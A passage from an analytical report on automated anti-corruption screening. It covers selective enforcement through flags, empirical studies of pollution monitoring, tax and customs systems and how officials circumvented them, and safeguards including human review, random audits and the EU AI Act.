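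Prosecutors allege that a criminal group chose the winners of AKSHI contracts in advance and used intimidation and violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals. Prosecutors have investigated 19 procurement procedures worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Police arrested one of the two alleged leaders in August 2026 after months of searching. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors have seized assets worth €40 million. The former director, the deputy and the arrested businessman deny the accusations, according to Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* (2026).

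In September, a court suspended the head of Albania's intelligence service as part of the case and ordered her house arrest at SPAK's request. Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026) reports that prosecutors are investigating her for assisting an offender and disclosing secret or classified information, though not all the details are public.

The charges concern tenders, not Diella's output, but the alleged scheme shows how people could defeat procurement software without changing its code. A bidder's appeal is a useful warning sign. If someone forces the bidder to withdraw it, software that counts only active appeals will show no complaints about the tender. Some of AKSHI's procurement is also a state secret, so a system that reads only public records would miss it.

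The investigation also suggests that human enforcement does not always spare the powerful. SPAK has pursued the leaders of a sensitive state agency and a serving intelligence chief, and none of these reports says that software started the case.

### How a flag makes a chosen case look neutral

Suppose the software flags 800 corrupt opponents and 800 corrupt allies, and officials investigate 400 of the opponents and 80 of the allies. In each of the 400 cases against opponents, the prosecutor can truthfully say that the software flagged the defendant using the same rules it applied to everyone. The evidence may also be sound. But the prosecutor's statement leaves out the 720 allies whom the software also flagged and nobody investigated.

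A judge in one of these cases would have to decide whether the defendant took a bribe, and may never learn who else was flagged. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Political Bias in U.S. Anticorruption Enforcement* points out that a case can be both well founded and politically motivated. Convicting a guilty opponent therefore does not show that the defendant was chosen fairly.

Without software, the defendant could at least ask why the prosecutor became interested. Once software has flagged the case, the prosecutor has a ready answer that seems to have nothing to do with politics. U4 warns that people's tendency to accept automated results can help justify abuse, because a calculation appears rational and beyond argument.

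The absence of a flag can protect an ally in the same way. A minister can announce that the system checked a friend's contracts and flagged nothing. In the example, the software misses 20% of corrupt people even when nobody interferes with it, so a clean result is weak evidence of innocence. It is weaker still if the minister helped decide which databases the software could search.

### What a public record can expose

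The same flags can embarrass the officials who ignore them. Nyhan and Rehavi note that critics of a political prosecution have to argue that the defendant would have been treated differently as a member of the other party, which is impossible to test in a single case. A full record of flags provides a comparison. If it shows that officials opened cases on 10% of the flags on allies and 50% of those on opponents, a journalist can calculate the difference without knowing who is corrupt. Dates would also show whether opponents' cases move faster before elections.

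In environmental enforcement, Brazil's satellite maps of forest clearing have already shown that federal agencies ignored more than 99% of incidents. Without the maps, the agencies could have said that they responded whenever they learned of a problem, and nobody could have shown otherwise.

A lower rate of opened investigations for flagged political allies does not prove favouritism, since their flags might concern smaller contracts or rest on weaker evidence. Publishing a list of flags would harm some honest people, though less if it listed contracts rather than individuals.

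Someone also has to keep reading the flagged cases. Rosie, the Brazilian program that checked politicians' expense claims, posted suspicious ones on Twitter and encouraged followers to investigate. According to U4, attention faded after the initial excitement, and the bot is no longer active.

A public record also omits people who were never flagged. In the example with the missing link to the company register, officials investigate half of the flagged allies and half of the flagged opponents, so the published figures look fair. But corrupt opponents are still four times as likely as corrupt allies to be investigated, because most of the corrupt allies were never flagged.

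## Whether screening everyone reduces favouritism or moves it

Public records can show that officials follow up flags unevenly, but not whether they would have been fairer without the software. Running the same automated checks on every contract or official should help most where officials had never looked into their allies. To measure how much this helps, researchers have to compare places that introduced such checks with places that did not.

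### What a good test needs

Researchers would need to know who had political ties, preferably from a record made before the screening began. People leave parties and resign directorships once an investigation looks likely, so a later list would miss some well-connected offenders.

The change in screening also has to be unrelated to those ties. If a government starts with the regions its rivals run, cases against rivals will rise even if the software is neutral. Choosing the order of regions by lottery would solve this, and a timetable based on something like population might nearly do so.

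Finally, the researchers have to follow cases from the flag to the sanction, because if they stopped at the flag, they would miss any favouritism among investigators and prosecutors.

The calculation itself is simple. Let G be the share of unconnected offenders who receive a penalty, minus the same share for connected offenders. Then

effect on the gap = (change in G where screening began) − (change in G where it did not)

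A negative result means that screening narrowed the gap. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups of places equally, such as a national crackdown. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. G is hard to measure because it includes offenders whom nobody has caught. Measuring it requires random audits, or some other measure of wrongdoing that the officials involved can't influence.

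None of the studies of corruption screening reviewed here meets all three conditions. The Brazilian work on party-neutral targeting recorded parties but changed audits only in a simulation. The experiment in Senegal changed real audits, but they were tax audits, and the researchers did not compare firms by political ties. In American tax enforcement, Egerod found that companies that hired a former member of Congress were less likely to face an audit and paid smaller fines. The authorities also more often let the time limit run out on these companies' doubtful tax claims. These findings cover several steps of enforcement, including one where officials only had to wait, but the study did not test a change in screening.

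The closest evidence comes from studies of environmental enforcement, tax and customs. In each field, screening everyone could reduce favouritism, leave it in place at a later step, or move it to the people who run the system. Most of the studies measure only one or two of these outcomes.

### Automated pollution stations in China

China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality. Cities' own environmental bureaus used to collect and submit the readings without any outside check, so a leader who did not want to restrain a profitable factory could report lower pollution readings. This is only partly comparable to sparing political allies, because it concerns environmental enforcement and the favour goes to local industry and the leader's own career.

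The government then automated the stations, which began sending their readings to the centre in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2020), Greenstone, He and colleagues compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10, a measure of particles in the air, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. The equipment for measuring PM10 had not changed, and satellite data showed no jump in actual pollution.

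Greenstone and colleagues could make separate estimates for 74 cities and found clear underreporting in 33. Underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Some cities had automated before their deadline and might have picked a convenient date, so the researchers also checked the cities that switched exactly on the deadline.

Automation therefore removed one way of hiding pollution. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) studied whether anyone acted on the better data in 177 cities that received their first stations in 2015. Using more than 55,000 enforcement records, they compared firms close to a station with firms further away in the same city. The chance of a penalty or other enforcement action rose by 60% for firms within 10 kilometres. Enforcement of rules on water and solid waste did not change, which suggests that the stations caused the increase,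 not a general environmental campaign. These figures come from the 2020 draft, so the published ones may differ.

Enforcement was also better targeted. Cities with stations punished heavy polluters more severely and took more action in dry periods, when less rain clears the air. Cities without stations showed no such pattern.

To measure the effect on whole cities, Axbard and Deng used the central government's rule for assigning stations, which was based on population and area. Each additional station raised enforcement by about 20% and lowered satellite-measured pollution by about 3%. The typical city in the sample was due three stations.

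This is the best evidence that automated monitoring can change what officials do, because it includes the sanctions imposed and an independent measure of the offence. But it doesn't show whether a factory owner with friends in city hall fared better than one without. The effect also seems to have depended on the mayor's career prospects, since Axbard and Deng found that the stations worked only where the mayor was young enough to hope for promotion.

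Cities also concentrated on the places where the stations could detect an improvement. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution near automated stations fell by 3.2% compared with areas further away. The whole city may still have become cleaner, but people living far from a station got less of the benefit. The equivalent in corruption work would be an agency that cleans up its tenders, because software checks them, but not its direct contracts.

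### Buying from the company that runs the stations

Some local officials found cruder ways to influence automated stations. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and gave them to six private companies.

It tried to keep the companies independent. The environment ministry paid them, so they did not rely on the cities for operating costs. Each company ran stations in several scattered provinces, but none in its home city. But the cities could still buy other things from them, such as equipment for the stations that cities run themselves.

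In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) compared each city's purchases from the company that ran its stations with its purchases from the other five companies. After the reform, the chance of a contract in any quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the city's own operator than for the others, from a base rate of 12.5%. These figures cover only cities and companies that did business with each other at some point between 2015 and 2018, but the result held when the researchers included the rest.

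After a city signed a contract with its operator, reported pollution fell by between 3.3% and 5%, depending on the measure, while satellites detected no significant change. The extra contracts came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the March 2018 National People's Congress, and so could still expect promotion. Cities with older secretaries showed no increase. There is an innocent explanation for the contracts, since a company that already has technicians in a city can serve it more cheaply and officials get to know its work, but that does not explain the change in reported pollution.

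Satellite estimates are less precise than ground readings, so a small real improvement might have gone unnoticed. Nobody observed a deal either, but collusion still explains the timing, the ages and the gap between the two measures better than convenience does.

Penalties also shifted. Before a contract, a polluting plant had about a 2.9% chance of receiving an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter. Fisman and colleagues' estimates imply that after a contract this chance rose by about 1.8 percentage points for plants 30 to 45 kilometres from a station and fell by about 0.4 percentage points for plants within 15 kilometres. Most of the change was extra enforcement against distant plants, which tend to be smaller and to pollute less. A city could keep up its enforcement figures this way without penalising its biggest employers.

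Fisman and colleagues also roughly estimated the damage. Among cities with high initial pollution, fine-particle pollution fell by about 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less in those that signed such contracts than in those that did not. Axbard and Deng put the monitoring programme's whole benefit at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, which would mean the contracts cancelled between 65% and 130% of the gain in those cities. This range is a guess, because the two studies cover different sets of cities and cities chose whether to sign.

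Axbard and Deng had found that outsourcing made the stations more effective. Once the companies took over, the stations' data agreed more closely with the satellite data, and each additional station had a larger effect on enforcement. Both findings can be right. Outsourcing probably improved the data on average, while some cities gradually found a new way to influence the stations.

### Golden Tax III

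Tax enforcement in China offers a more direct comparison because researchers can identify companies with political ties. According to Lin's *Political ties squeeze tax revenue*, local governments under the old system controlled the budgets and appointments of local tax bureaus, and often owned the companies that the bureaus taxed. Companies normally pay more tax where enforcement is stricter, but among listed companies between 2003 and 2013, that relationship was up to 85% weaker for those with politically connected boards.

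The national tax authority rolled out a computer system called Golden Tax III region by region from February 2013 to late 2016. It covers every type of tax, compares companies' figures with data from customs, social security and other agencies, and issues warnings about anomalies. Company data go directly to the provincial level, which leaves local officials less room to do favours.

The studies mostly find that screening affects connected companies less than others. If connected companies had been getting away with more, a neutral system might affect them most.

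Companies as a whole avoided less tax. *Can government improve tax compliance by adopting advanced information technology?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) estimated tax sheltering from the gap between the profit that listed companies report to shareholders and their taxable income. It found that the system reduced sheltering by 1.88 percentage points, partly by improving enforcement in provinces short of inspectors. *Tax administration digitization and corporate tax avoidance* (2025) also found less avoidance among 2,032 listed companies, but the effect was larger for private companies than for others.

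The most direct measure of political ties comes from Fang and Xia (2025), in *税收征管数字化与企业盈余管理的策略性选择*. They counted a company as connected if its chair or general manager had ever held a government post or sat in a people's congress or political consultative conference. They studied earnings management, which means adjusting reported profits, for example by booking sales early. Golden Tax III significantly reduced two forms of it among private companies and among companies without ties, but had no significant effect on state-owned or connected companies.

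That suggests favouritism survived the new system, but the evidence is weak. Fang and Xia analysed the groups separately, and a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another do not show that the effects differ. Inflating profits is also very different from getting a favour from the tax office. None of these studies tracks whether the system flagged a connected company and an official then ignored the flag.

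There are several other reasons why state-owned and connected companies might have changed less:

- **Tax as a dividend.** When the state owns a company, its tax payments go to its main shareholder. *Ownership Structure and Tax Avoidance*, a 2014 manuscript, argues that managers of state-owned companies therefore have less reason to avoid tax, which would leave the system less avoidance to stop.
- **Soft budgets.** State-owned companies can often count on the government to cover their losses, so they may pay less attention to tax costs. Fang and Xia add that connected companies pursue political aims as well as profit and so respond less to any change in policy.
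- **Better information beforehand.** Private companies probably had more to hide from the authorities, so cross-checking had more to uncover.
- **An earlier crackdown.** A national campaign against corrupt officials began just before the rollout. Lin reports that it reduced the number of connected companies and made tax enforcement more effective. Some of the favours may have ended before the software arrived.

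The dividend argument works better for companies owned by the central government than for those owned by a city. Since 2002, local governments have had to give the central government half of the corporate income tax they collect. Lin reports that companies owned by local governments started avoiding more tax after that change, which suggests that their owners did not regard tax as money paid to themselves.

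One result suggests that the system did limit local favours. Fang and Xia found significant effects among companies that dealt with local tax bureaus but none among those that dealt with the national bureaus, which did not answer to local governments. Local bureaus had the most room for favours, so a system that reduced favours should have had its largest effect there. Chu, Shan and Tian (2025) provide some indirect support in *Corrupt tax bureau commissioners and corporate tax avoidance*. They found that private companies' effective tax rates were 1% lower under corrupt regional tax chiefs, whose influence was weaker where better information was available.

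Researchers would need the system's warnings and a record of which ones tax officials pursued to tell these explanations apart. If officials pursued equally serious warnings less often for connected companies, that would be strong evidence of favouritism at a later step.

### What companies did instead

It is clearer that companies changed their methods. As the two forms of earnings management became less common, Fang and Xia found more of a third, though the increase is only marginally significant. In this third form, a company relabels an ordinary cost as a one-off loss to make its main business look more profitable. This does not change total profit or tax, so there was no reason for Golden Tax III to check it.

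The gradual rollout also let business groups with companies in regions both with and without the system move profit to the regions without it, for example by selling goods cheaply to their own subsidiaries there. Zhang and Fang (2024), in *税收征管数字化与企业集团的利润转移行为*, studied 1,005 listed business groups and estimate that groups moved about 154 billion yuan this way between 2013 and 2016. The estimate may be too high because it treats the whole difference in after-tax profit between these groups and groups entirely outside the system as shifted profit.

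Groups whose leaders had held public office moved less profit. Zhang and Fang think these groups were afraid of drawing attention to their relationships with tax officials. The groups may also have had less need to move profits if those relationships still protected them at home.

This kind of displacement should shrink once every region has the system, and groups that were entirely inside the pilot regions did report lower after-tax profits. Screening everyone therefore has an advantage over screening some because it leaves no unscreened regions, but it does nothing about methods that the software does not check.

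### The customs computer in Madagascar

A study of customs enforcement in Madagascar shows most clearly how insiders can manipulate a system meant to prevent favours. Customs duties and taxes supply 48% of the country's tax revenue, mostly through the port of Toamasina. Importers there file declarations through brokers. To stop brokers from choosing a friendly inspector, a computer is supposed to assign each declaration to the inspector with the lightest workload, which makes the pairing close to random.

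Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption in Customs*, tested whether it did. The details here come from their 2021 working paper. For each inspector and broker, they calculated

excess share = inspector's share of that broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

If an inspector handles 6% of all declarations but 30% of one broker's, the excess is 24 percentage points. Chance produces some excess, so the researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and counted only inspector-broker pairings that would almost never occur by chance. These pairings accounted for 10.3% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017.

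The declarations in these pairings tended to carry higher tax rates and risk scores, but the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to record fraud. The higher scores were appropriate, and the favouritism came after the scoring. According to Chalendard and colleagues, without the scheme these declarations would have brought in 26% more tax, and the port as a whole 3% more.

The problem did not show up in ordinary performance figures. The inspectors most involved were assigned the most valuable shipments under the scheme, so they collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, and an agency that ranked its staff by revenue would have rewarded them.

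The researchers think brokers bribed IT staff or the port manager, who could reassign declarations, to get the inspector they wanted. After seeing early results, the head of customs punished some inspectors and suspended the head of the IT department. From 18 November 2017, an outside company, GasyNet, assigned the inspectors using its own software. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

The excess pairings returned about four months later. Customs IT staff had found a way to briefly switch off the automatic notices that GasyNet received about new declarations. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7%, and the withheld declarations were on average riskier and more heavily taxed. When GasyNet did assign the inspector, there was hardly any excess pairing. The few pairs that met unusually often by chance showed no sign of special treatment, so familiarity alone is unlikely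 to explain the leniency.

The new scheme affected fewer declarations but cost the port nearly as much revenue. Over the year or so of outside assignment, the port would have collected an estimated 2.6% more revenue without the manipulation, compared with 3% before the reform. The first four months were almost free of manipulation, so the later losses may have been higher than under the old scheme, at close to 4% if revenue was spread evenly over the year.

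GasyNet could identify the missing declarations by comparing its own list with the list of goods that had cleared customs. Better IT infrastructure eventually ended the manipulation.

These were commercial and personal ties, and the study did not look at politics. Chalendard and colleagues also warn that the reform was not a natural experiment. The punishments came at about the same time as the new software, so fear may explain some of the early improvement. But the pairings returned almost only among withheld declarations, which is strong evidence that somebody was controlling the assignments. A separate randomised trial in Madagascar's customs, by Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), found that better information helped curb fraud but that corruption appeared to weaken its effect.

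### Reduction or relocation

The table sets out what the main studies found about each possible outcome.

| Study and field | Less favouritism | Same favouritism at a later step | New favouritism among those who run the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstone and colleagues: pollution data | Less hiding of pollution | Not measured | Not measured |
| Axbard and Deng: environmental enforcement | More penalties, better aimed; political ties not measured | Not measured | Stations worked better once cities lost control of them |
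| Yang and colleagues: environmental enforcement | Cleaner air near stations relative to elsewhere | Not measured; effort concentrated near stations | Not measured |
| Fisman and colleagues: environmental enforcement | Not found | Penalties shifted towards smaller, distant plants | Likely, through contracts with station operators |
| Golden Tax III studies: tax | Less avoidance overall; some sign of fewer local favours | Possible, but other explanations fit | Not measured |
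| Chalendard and colleagues: customs | Almost none of the suspicious pairings for four months | Leniency towards high-risk declarations | Yes, among IT staff |

The evidence indicates that favouritism fell at the step the government automated, but in some places new favours then appeared at a step still left to people. There is good evidence that automated systems make some offences harder to hide and can lead to more enforcement. The evidence does not show that they reduce political favouritism, because no study reviewed here has compared how officials treat equally guilty allies and opponents before and after screening.

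The losses from workarounds were large where researchers could estimate them. In Madagascar the new scheme cost nearly as much as the old one, and in the more polluted Chinese cities the contracts may have cancelled most of the benefit. Such losses are probably less common than these cases suggest, because economists are more likely to write about systems that somebody manipulated.

Screening seems most likely to reduce favouritism when officials did favours by hiding something a machine can now record, and when a superior rewards officials for acting on that record. The Chinese pollution stations met both conditions in cities with ambitious mayors. Ambition had the opposite effect once cities could do business with the station operators, because leaders who wanted promotion then had a reason to influence the readings. The effect of screening therefore also depends on whether the people under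 scrutiny can reward those who run the system, and whether anybody has an independent record to check its output against, such as a satellite image or a list of cleared shipments.

Favouritism is more likely to persist at a later step when officials can still ignore a correct warning without facing consequences, as inspectors in Toamasina could. New favouritism is a particular risk when a few technicians control the system and deal with the same companies every week.

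In all these cases, the people at the top wanted the system to work, and the resistance came from below. China's central government wanted cleaner air and more tax revenue, and the head of Madagascar's customs wanted honest assignments. An anti-corruption system that flags a president's friends would have to work without that support, and the people who decide whether to keep it running would be the ones showing the favouritism it is supposed to reduce.

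## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Automation bias and selective enforcement need different safeguards. Training may help an auditor who believes every flag, but it will not stop a director who assigns only the flags on opponents. Policymakers have relied most on human review, which is meant to counter excessive trust in software.

### Human review

Having a reviewer read each flag before the agency acts on it helps a great deal if the reviewer can tell correct flags from wrong ones. Suppose software produces 1,000 flags, of which 40 are correct. A reviewer who dismisses 70% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones passes on 288 wrong flags and 36 correct ones, which raises precision (the share of flags that are correct) from 4% to 11%. A reviewer who can't tell them apart and dismisses half of each passes on 480 wrong flags and 20 correct ones, which leaves precision at 4% and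 loses half of the corrupt cases.

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that governments have assumed reviewers can tell when the software is wrong. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to the software too much and often override it in the wrong cases. The policies also make bad software easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any complaint about accuracy by saying that a person checks the results. If something then goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

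Developers at CGU, Brazil's comptroller's office, worried little about bias because their tools only supported inspectors, which is much the reasoning Green describes. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of human review, and then to get public approval of the plan before using the software. An anti-corruption agency could gather evidence about its human review by adding known false flags to its auditors' work and counting how many they catch. Public approval is a weaker protection where the government under scrutiny also controls the approval process.

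Recent experiments support part of Green's argument. The food-stamp caseworkers tested in 2025 often accepted a chatbot's wrong suggestions. But in the child protection experiment, outcomes improved even though workers did not focus on the highest-scoring cases, so it would be wrong to conclude that people add nothing.

Corruption investigators can also check more than a bail judge with a few minutes per defendant. They can request bank records and interview witnesses, and may find that a flag was wrong. This is a fair reply to Green about convictions, but it does little to address the harm to an honest supplier in the months before the case is dropped.

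Agencies can also give reviewers better incentives. Zerilli's review of research on AI in government found signs that officials use algorithms more carefully when they are accountable for their decisions. That seems at odds with the American judges who stuck more closely to recommendations to detain defendants when an election was approaching. The difference may be in what officials have to answer for. A judge whom voters will punish for one bad release is safest following the recommendation, but an auditor whose supervisor asks what they checked has a reason to check.

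Zerilli also recommends barring people from interfering when software is much better than they are at a task. The property valuations in Dakar might qualify, at least for expensive homes, but corruption flags do not, because showing that the software is better would require a reliable measure of who is corrupt, which seldom exists.

### Recording a view before seeing the score

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that its users have to think before they accept its output. In the simplest version, investigators write down whether they would open the case, and why, before the software shows them the score. The agency can then see every change of mind and later check whether it was an improvement. However, Zerilli reports that users tend to like a system less the more it forces them to pay attention.

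Recording a first answer is not enough by itself. The doctors in the dermatology experiment recorded one, yet they abandoned it in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the language model was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it can't show whether recording an answer first helped.

Auditors in corruption work often receive a file because the software flagged it, so hiding the score conceals little. An office could mix in some unflagged files without identifying them. Auditors would then spend time on contracts that are mostly clean, though these files could also serve as the office's random audits.

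### Showing error rates

An agency can display a flag's error rate beside it. Zerilli cites emerging evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about the low accuracy of criminal risk tools reduces some effects of automation bias.

Printing MARA's test precision of 81% beside a civil servant's name would make over-reliance worse, because half the people in that test were "corrupt". A more useful label would show how often auditors confirmed a violation in contracts with the same flag, for example in 14 of the last 200, though even that figure depends on how hard the auditors looked.

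People may also ignore the number, as most participants in the Dutch teacher experiments did. An accurate warning that most flags are wrong gives an official who wants to protect a friend an excuse to close the case.

### Keeping some audits random

When an office audits only those ranked highest, everyone at the bottom can infer that they will not be audited. The office also learns nothing about them, which is how feedback loops start. Selecting a share of audits by lottery addresses both problems.

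The cost is easy to estimate:

cases lost ≈ number of audits × random share × (hit rate of targeted audits − hit rate of random audits)

In the Brazilian simulation, the hit rate was 85.6% for targeted audits and 46.6% for random ones. At those rates, making a fifth of the 203 yearly audits random would catch about 16 fewer corrupt municipalities than the 174 found by targeting alone. If the true hit rate of targeted audits is nearer 70%, as the stricter test of the model suggests, the loss would be about 10 out of 142.

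In return, the office gets data that it can use to correct its model. Each audited contract has to count for all the similar contracts that the office could have drawn instead:

estimated number of corrupt contracts = sum of 1 ÷ π over the audited contracts that proved corrupt

Here π is the chance that the office would audit that contract. Suppose an office has 10,000 contracts and audits the 160 with the highest scores, plus 40 drawn at random from the other 9,840. Each top-scoring contract has a π of 1 and counts once, while the others have a π of about 0.4%, so each one drawn counts 246 times. If auditors find 30 corrupt contracts at the top and two in the random sample, the estimated total is 30 + 2 × 246, or 522, of which the ranking missed 492. Without the random draw, π would be zero for those 9,840 contracts, and no calculation could account for the corrupt ones among them. The same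 weights can correct the training data when the office next updates its model.

But small random samples are very imprecise. With two cases in 40 audits, the true total in this example could be from about 90 to 1,700. If 1% of contracts are corrupt, 40 random audits have a two-in-three chance of finding nothing. An office would have to combine several years of random audits before retraining a model on them.

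The deterrent effect is probably small too. Forty-one random audits a year among Brazil's roughly 5,560 municipalities would give a low-ranked mayor a 0.7% yearly chance of an audit, or about 3% over a four-year term. An office can raise the odds for towns that spend more, as long as it records those odds. It also has to monitor how people respond, because a large increase in the chance of an audit in Chile led buyers to use auctions less, and there is no evidence that it made them more honest.

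Choosing cases at random is harder to manipulate than working from a list, but whoever runs the draw can still interfere with it. Customs staff in Madagascar, for example, bypassed near-random assignment by withholding declarations from the company that assigned inspectors. The office should therefore fix the full list of contracts before the draw and let an outside body make it. Random selection suits contracts better than people, since a prosecutor usually needs some ground for suspicion before searching a person's bank account.

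### Reasons for closing a flag

Agencies commonly record why they opened a case. To expose selective enforcement, they also need to record why they closed a flag without opening a case. A useful entry names the official who decided, the documents they checked and the innocent explanation they found. The decision also needs a deadline, because an official who has to justify closing a flag may otherwise leave it pending indefinitely. For example, the system could send any flag still undecided after 60 days to another office.

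Officials should have to give written reasons for opening a case as well as for closing a flag, because otherwise they will open weak cases to avoid the paperwork. At 15 minutes each, writing reasons for 5,000 flags would take 1,250 hours, or roughly three-quarters of one auditor's working year. Much of what they write may be stock phrases such as "no irregularity found".

A second team can make it riskier for officials to close flags with stock phrases by re-examining a random sample of closed flags. This also helps when comparing how officials treat allies and opponents, because flags on allies might really be weaker. In the earlier example, the software flags 80% of corrupt people and 20% of honest ones, and officials open 10% of the flags on allies and 50% of those on opponents. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are corrupt.

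| | Allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Flags closed | 2,340 | 1,300 |
| Corrupt people among the closed flags | 720 (31%) | 400 (31%) |

If the second team finds the same 31% in both groups, officials can't claim that they closed more flags on allies because the evidence was weaker. The second team has to be independent, because otherwise it is likely to repeat the first team's findings.

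### Thresholds and logs outside the agency

A ministry that controls its own threshold can raise it until its contracts are no longer flagged. Giving the decision to an outside body, such as a court of accounts or a parliamentary committee with opposition members, makes this harder. Before approving a change, that body could test the old and new thresholds on last year's contracts and publish which ministries would lose flags. A request to relax the rules for emergency purchases would look more suspicious if most of the lost flags involved one minister's suppliers.

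Outside bodies have their own political loyalties, and they may take months to correct a threshold that gives auditors too many false alarms. The formal threshold also matters little if the agency can audit only a fraction of the contracts above it.

An outside auditor also needs the system's log, including what data arrived, which version of the software ran, who saw each flag and what they did about it. Records that never reached the system won't be in the log, so the auditor should also compare the contracts the software screened with the treasury's payments. A similar comparison exposed the withheld customs declarations in Madagascar.

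The main risk is that the auditor becomes friendly with the agency, as some operators of China's pollution stations apparently did with the cities they monitored. A ban on other business between the auditor and the agencies it checks would prevent agencies from using such business to win the auditor over, but they could still promise a job later.

### Publishing flags

Publication lets outsiders see which flags officials ignored, and it stops a governor from holding a secret flag over a mayor.

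Publishing flags can do very large harm to innocent people. If corruption is rare, nearly everyone on a published list from a tool like MARA would be innocent, and a later correction would not reach everyone who had seen the list. Publishing contracts instead of names reduces the harm, but a small firm with one public contract is still easy to identify, and a bank or another buyer may act on the flag before the audit is finished.

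Publishing flags immediately would also prompt guilty people to move their money. An agency could instead publish a flag on a contract once it has made a decision, with the reason and the firm's reply, or after a fixed period if it hasn't decided. It could release totals much sooner, such as how many flags it opened and closed for each ministry or governing party. Named officials' scores should stay confidential, but the outside auditor should be able to read them.

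Publishing flags also helps people who want to avoid being flagged. If every tender open for nine days has a flag and no tender open for ten days does, bidders and buyers will soon work out the rule. Large contractors can probably learn it from experience anyway, so secrecy mostly disadvantages newcomers. In the German student experiment, participants who knew the rules made less extreme false claims to a machine than those who did not. Random audits provide some protection because changing the paperwork cannot lower a contract's chance of being selected.

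### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act covers some of these systems. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI that assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

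The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* illustrate the ban with a tax authority that screens everyone's returns for likely tax crimes. It uses a profile built from traits such as dual nationality and number of children, along with opaque inferred variables. The ban would normally cover this system because nothing ties any particular taxpayer to a crime. The guidelines date from February 2025 and are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

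A European prosecutor who ranked all civil servants by party membership, salary and rank would probably break the same rule. Adding other facts might make the system legal, but the guidelines require them to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a token extra variable would not be enough. A court of accounts' finding that an official had misused funds would probably qualify.

The ban covers only criminal offences, and the guidelines exclude administrative investigations into procurement or spending irregularities, even if these turn up evidence of crime. An agency could therefore try to avoid the ban by describing its score as predicting "irregularities", but that label is not decisive because EU courts can decide for themselves whether an offence is criminal in nature.

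The ban also protects only natural persons, so scores for companies normally fall outside it. The guidelines make a possible exception for sole traders, because a score for the business is also a score for its owner. A company's score might raise a similar question if it were based largely on the owner's private circumstances and investigators used it to judge the owner.

### Article 14 and automation bias

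Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

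None of this is in force yet for corruption scores. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes law enforcement tools. Systems already in use by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An anti-corruption agency that starts using a scoring tool in 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to comply.

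Many corruption flags may fall outside Article 14. The relevant high-risk category covers software that law enforcement authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to assess a person's risk of offending. This table shows how that category and the ban apply to typical corruption tools.

| What the software does | Article 5 ban | Article 14 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts crimes by named officials from their profiles alone | Applies | Irrelevant, since the system is illegal |
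| Helps police assess the risk of offending by an official whom verifiable facts already link to a crime | Does not apply | Will apply |
| Scores companies | Normally does not apply | Probably will not apply |
| Scores sole traders for likely crimes | May apply | May apply if police or prosecutors use it |
| Flags contracts for an audit office | Does not apply | Probably will not apply |

ODIS, the Bulgarian audit office's assistant, checks tenders for departures from procurement law and would probably fall in the last row. Article 14 would not help the auditors who use it, even if they were strongly inclined to over-rely on it.

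The Commission issued draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that the guidelines will not bind regulators but will probably become a benchmark. An agency can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer, because the draft treats the system's intended purpose as decisive, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

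Article 14 may achieve little even where it applies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't reduce an audit office's backlog or change how supervisors judge staff. A regulator can also check whether the warning is there much more easily than whether it reduces the bias.

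The EU's Court of Justice set a more demanding standard in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a ruling on software that screens air passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court required a person to review each match individually, by non-automated means and using objective criteria. According to the Commission's guidelines on banned practices, this may also help define "human assessment" under the AI Act, in which case an official who approves every flag without reviewing it would not meet the requirement.

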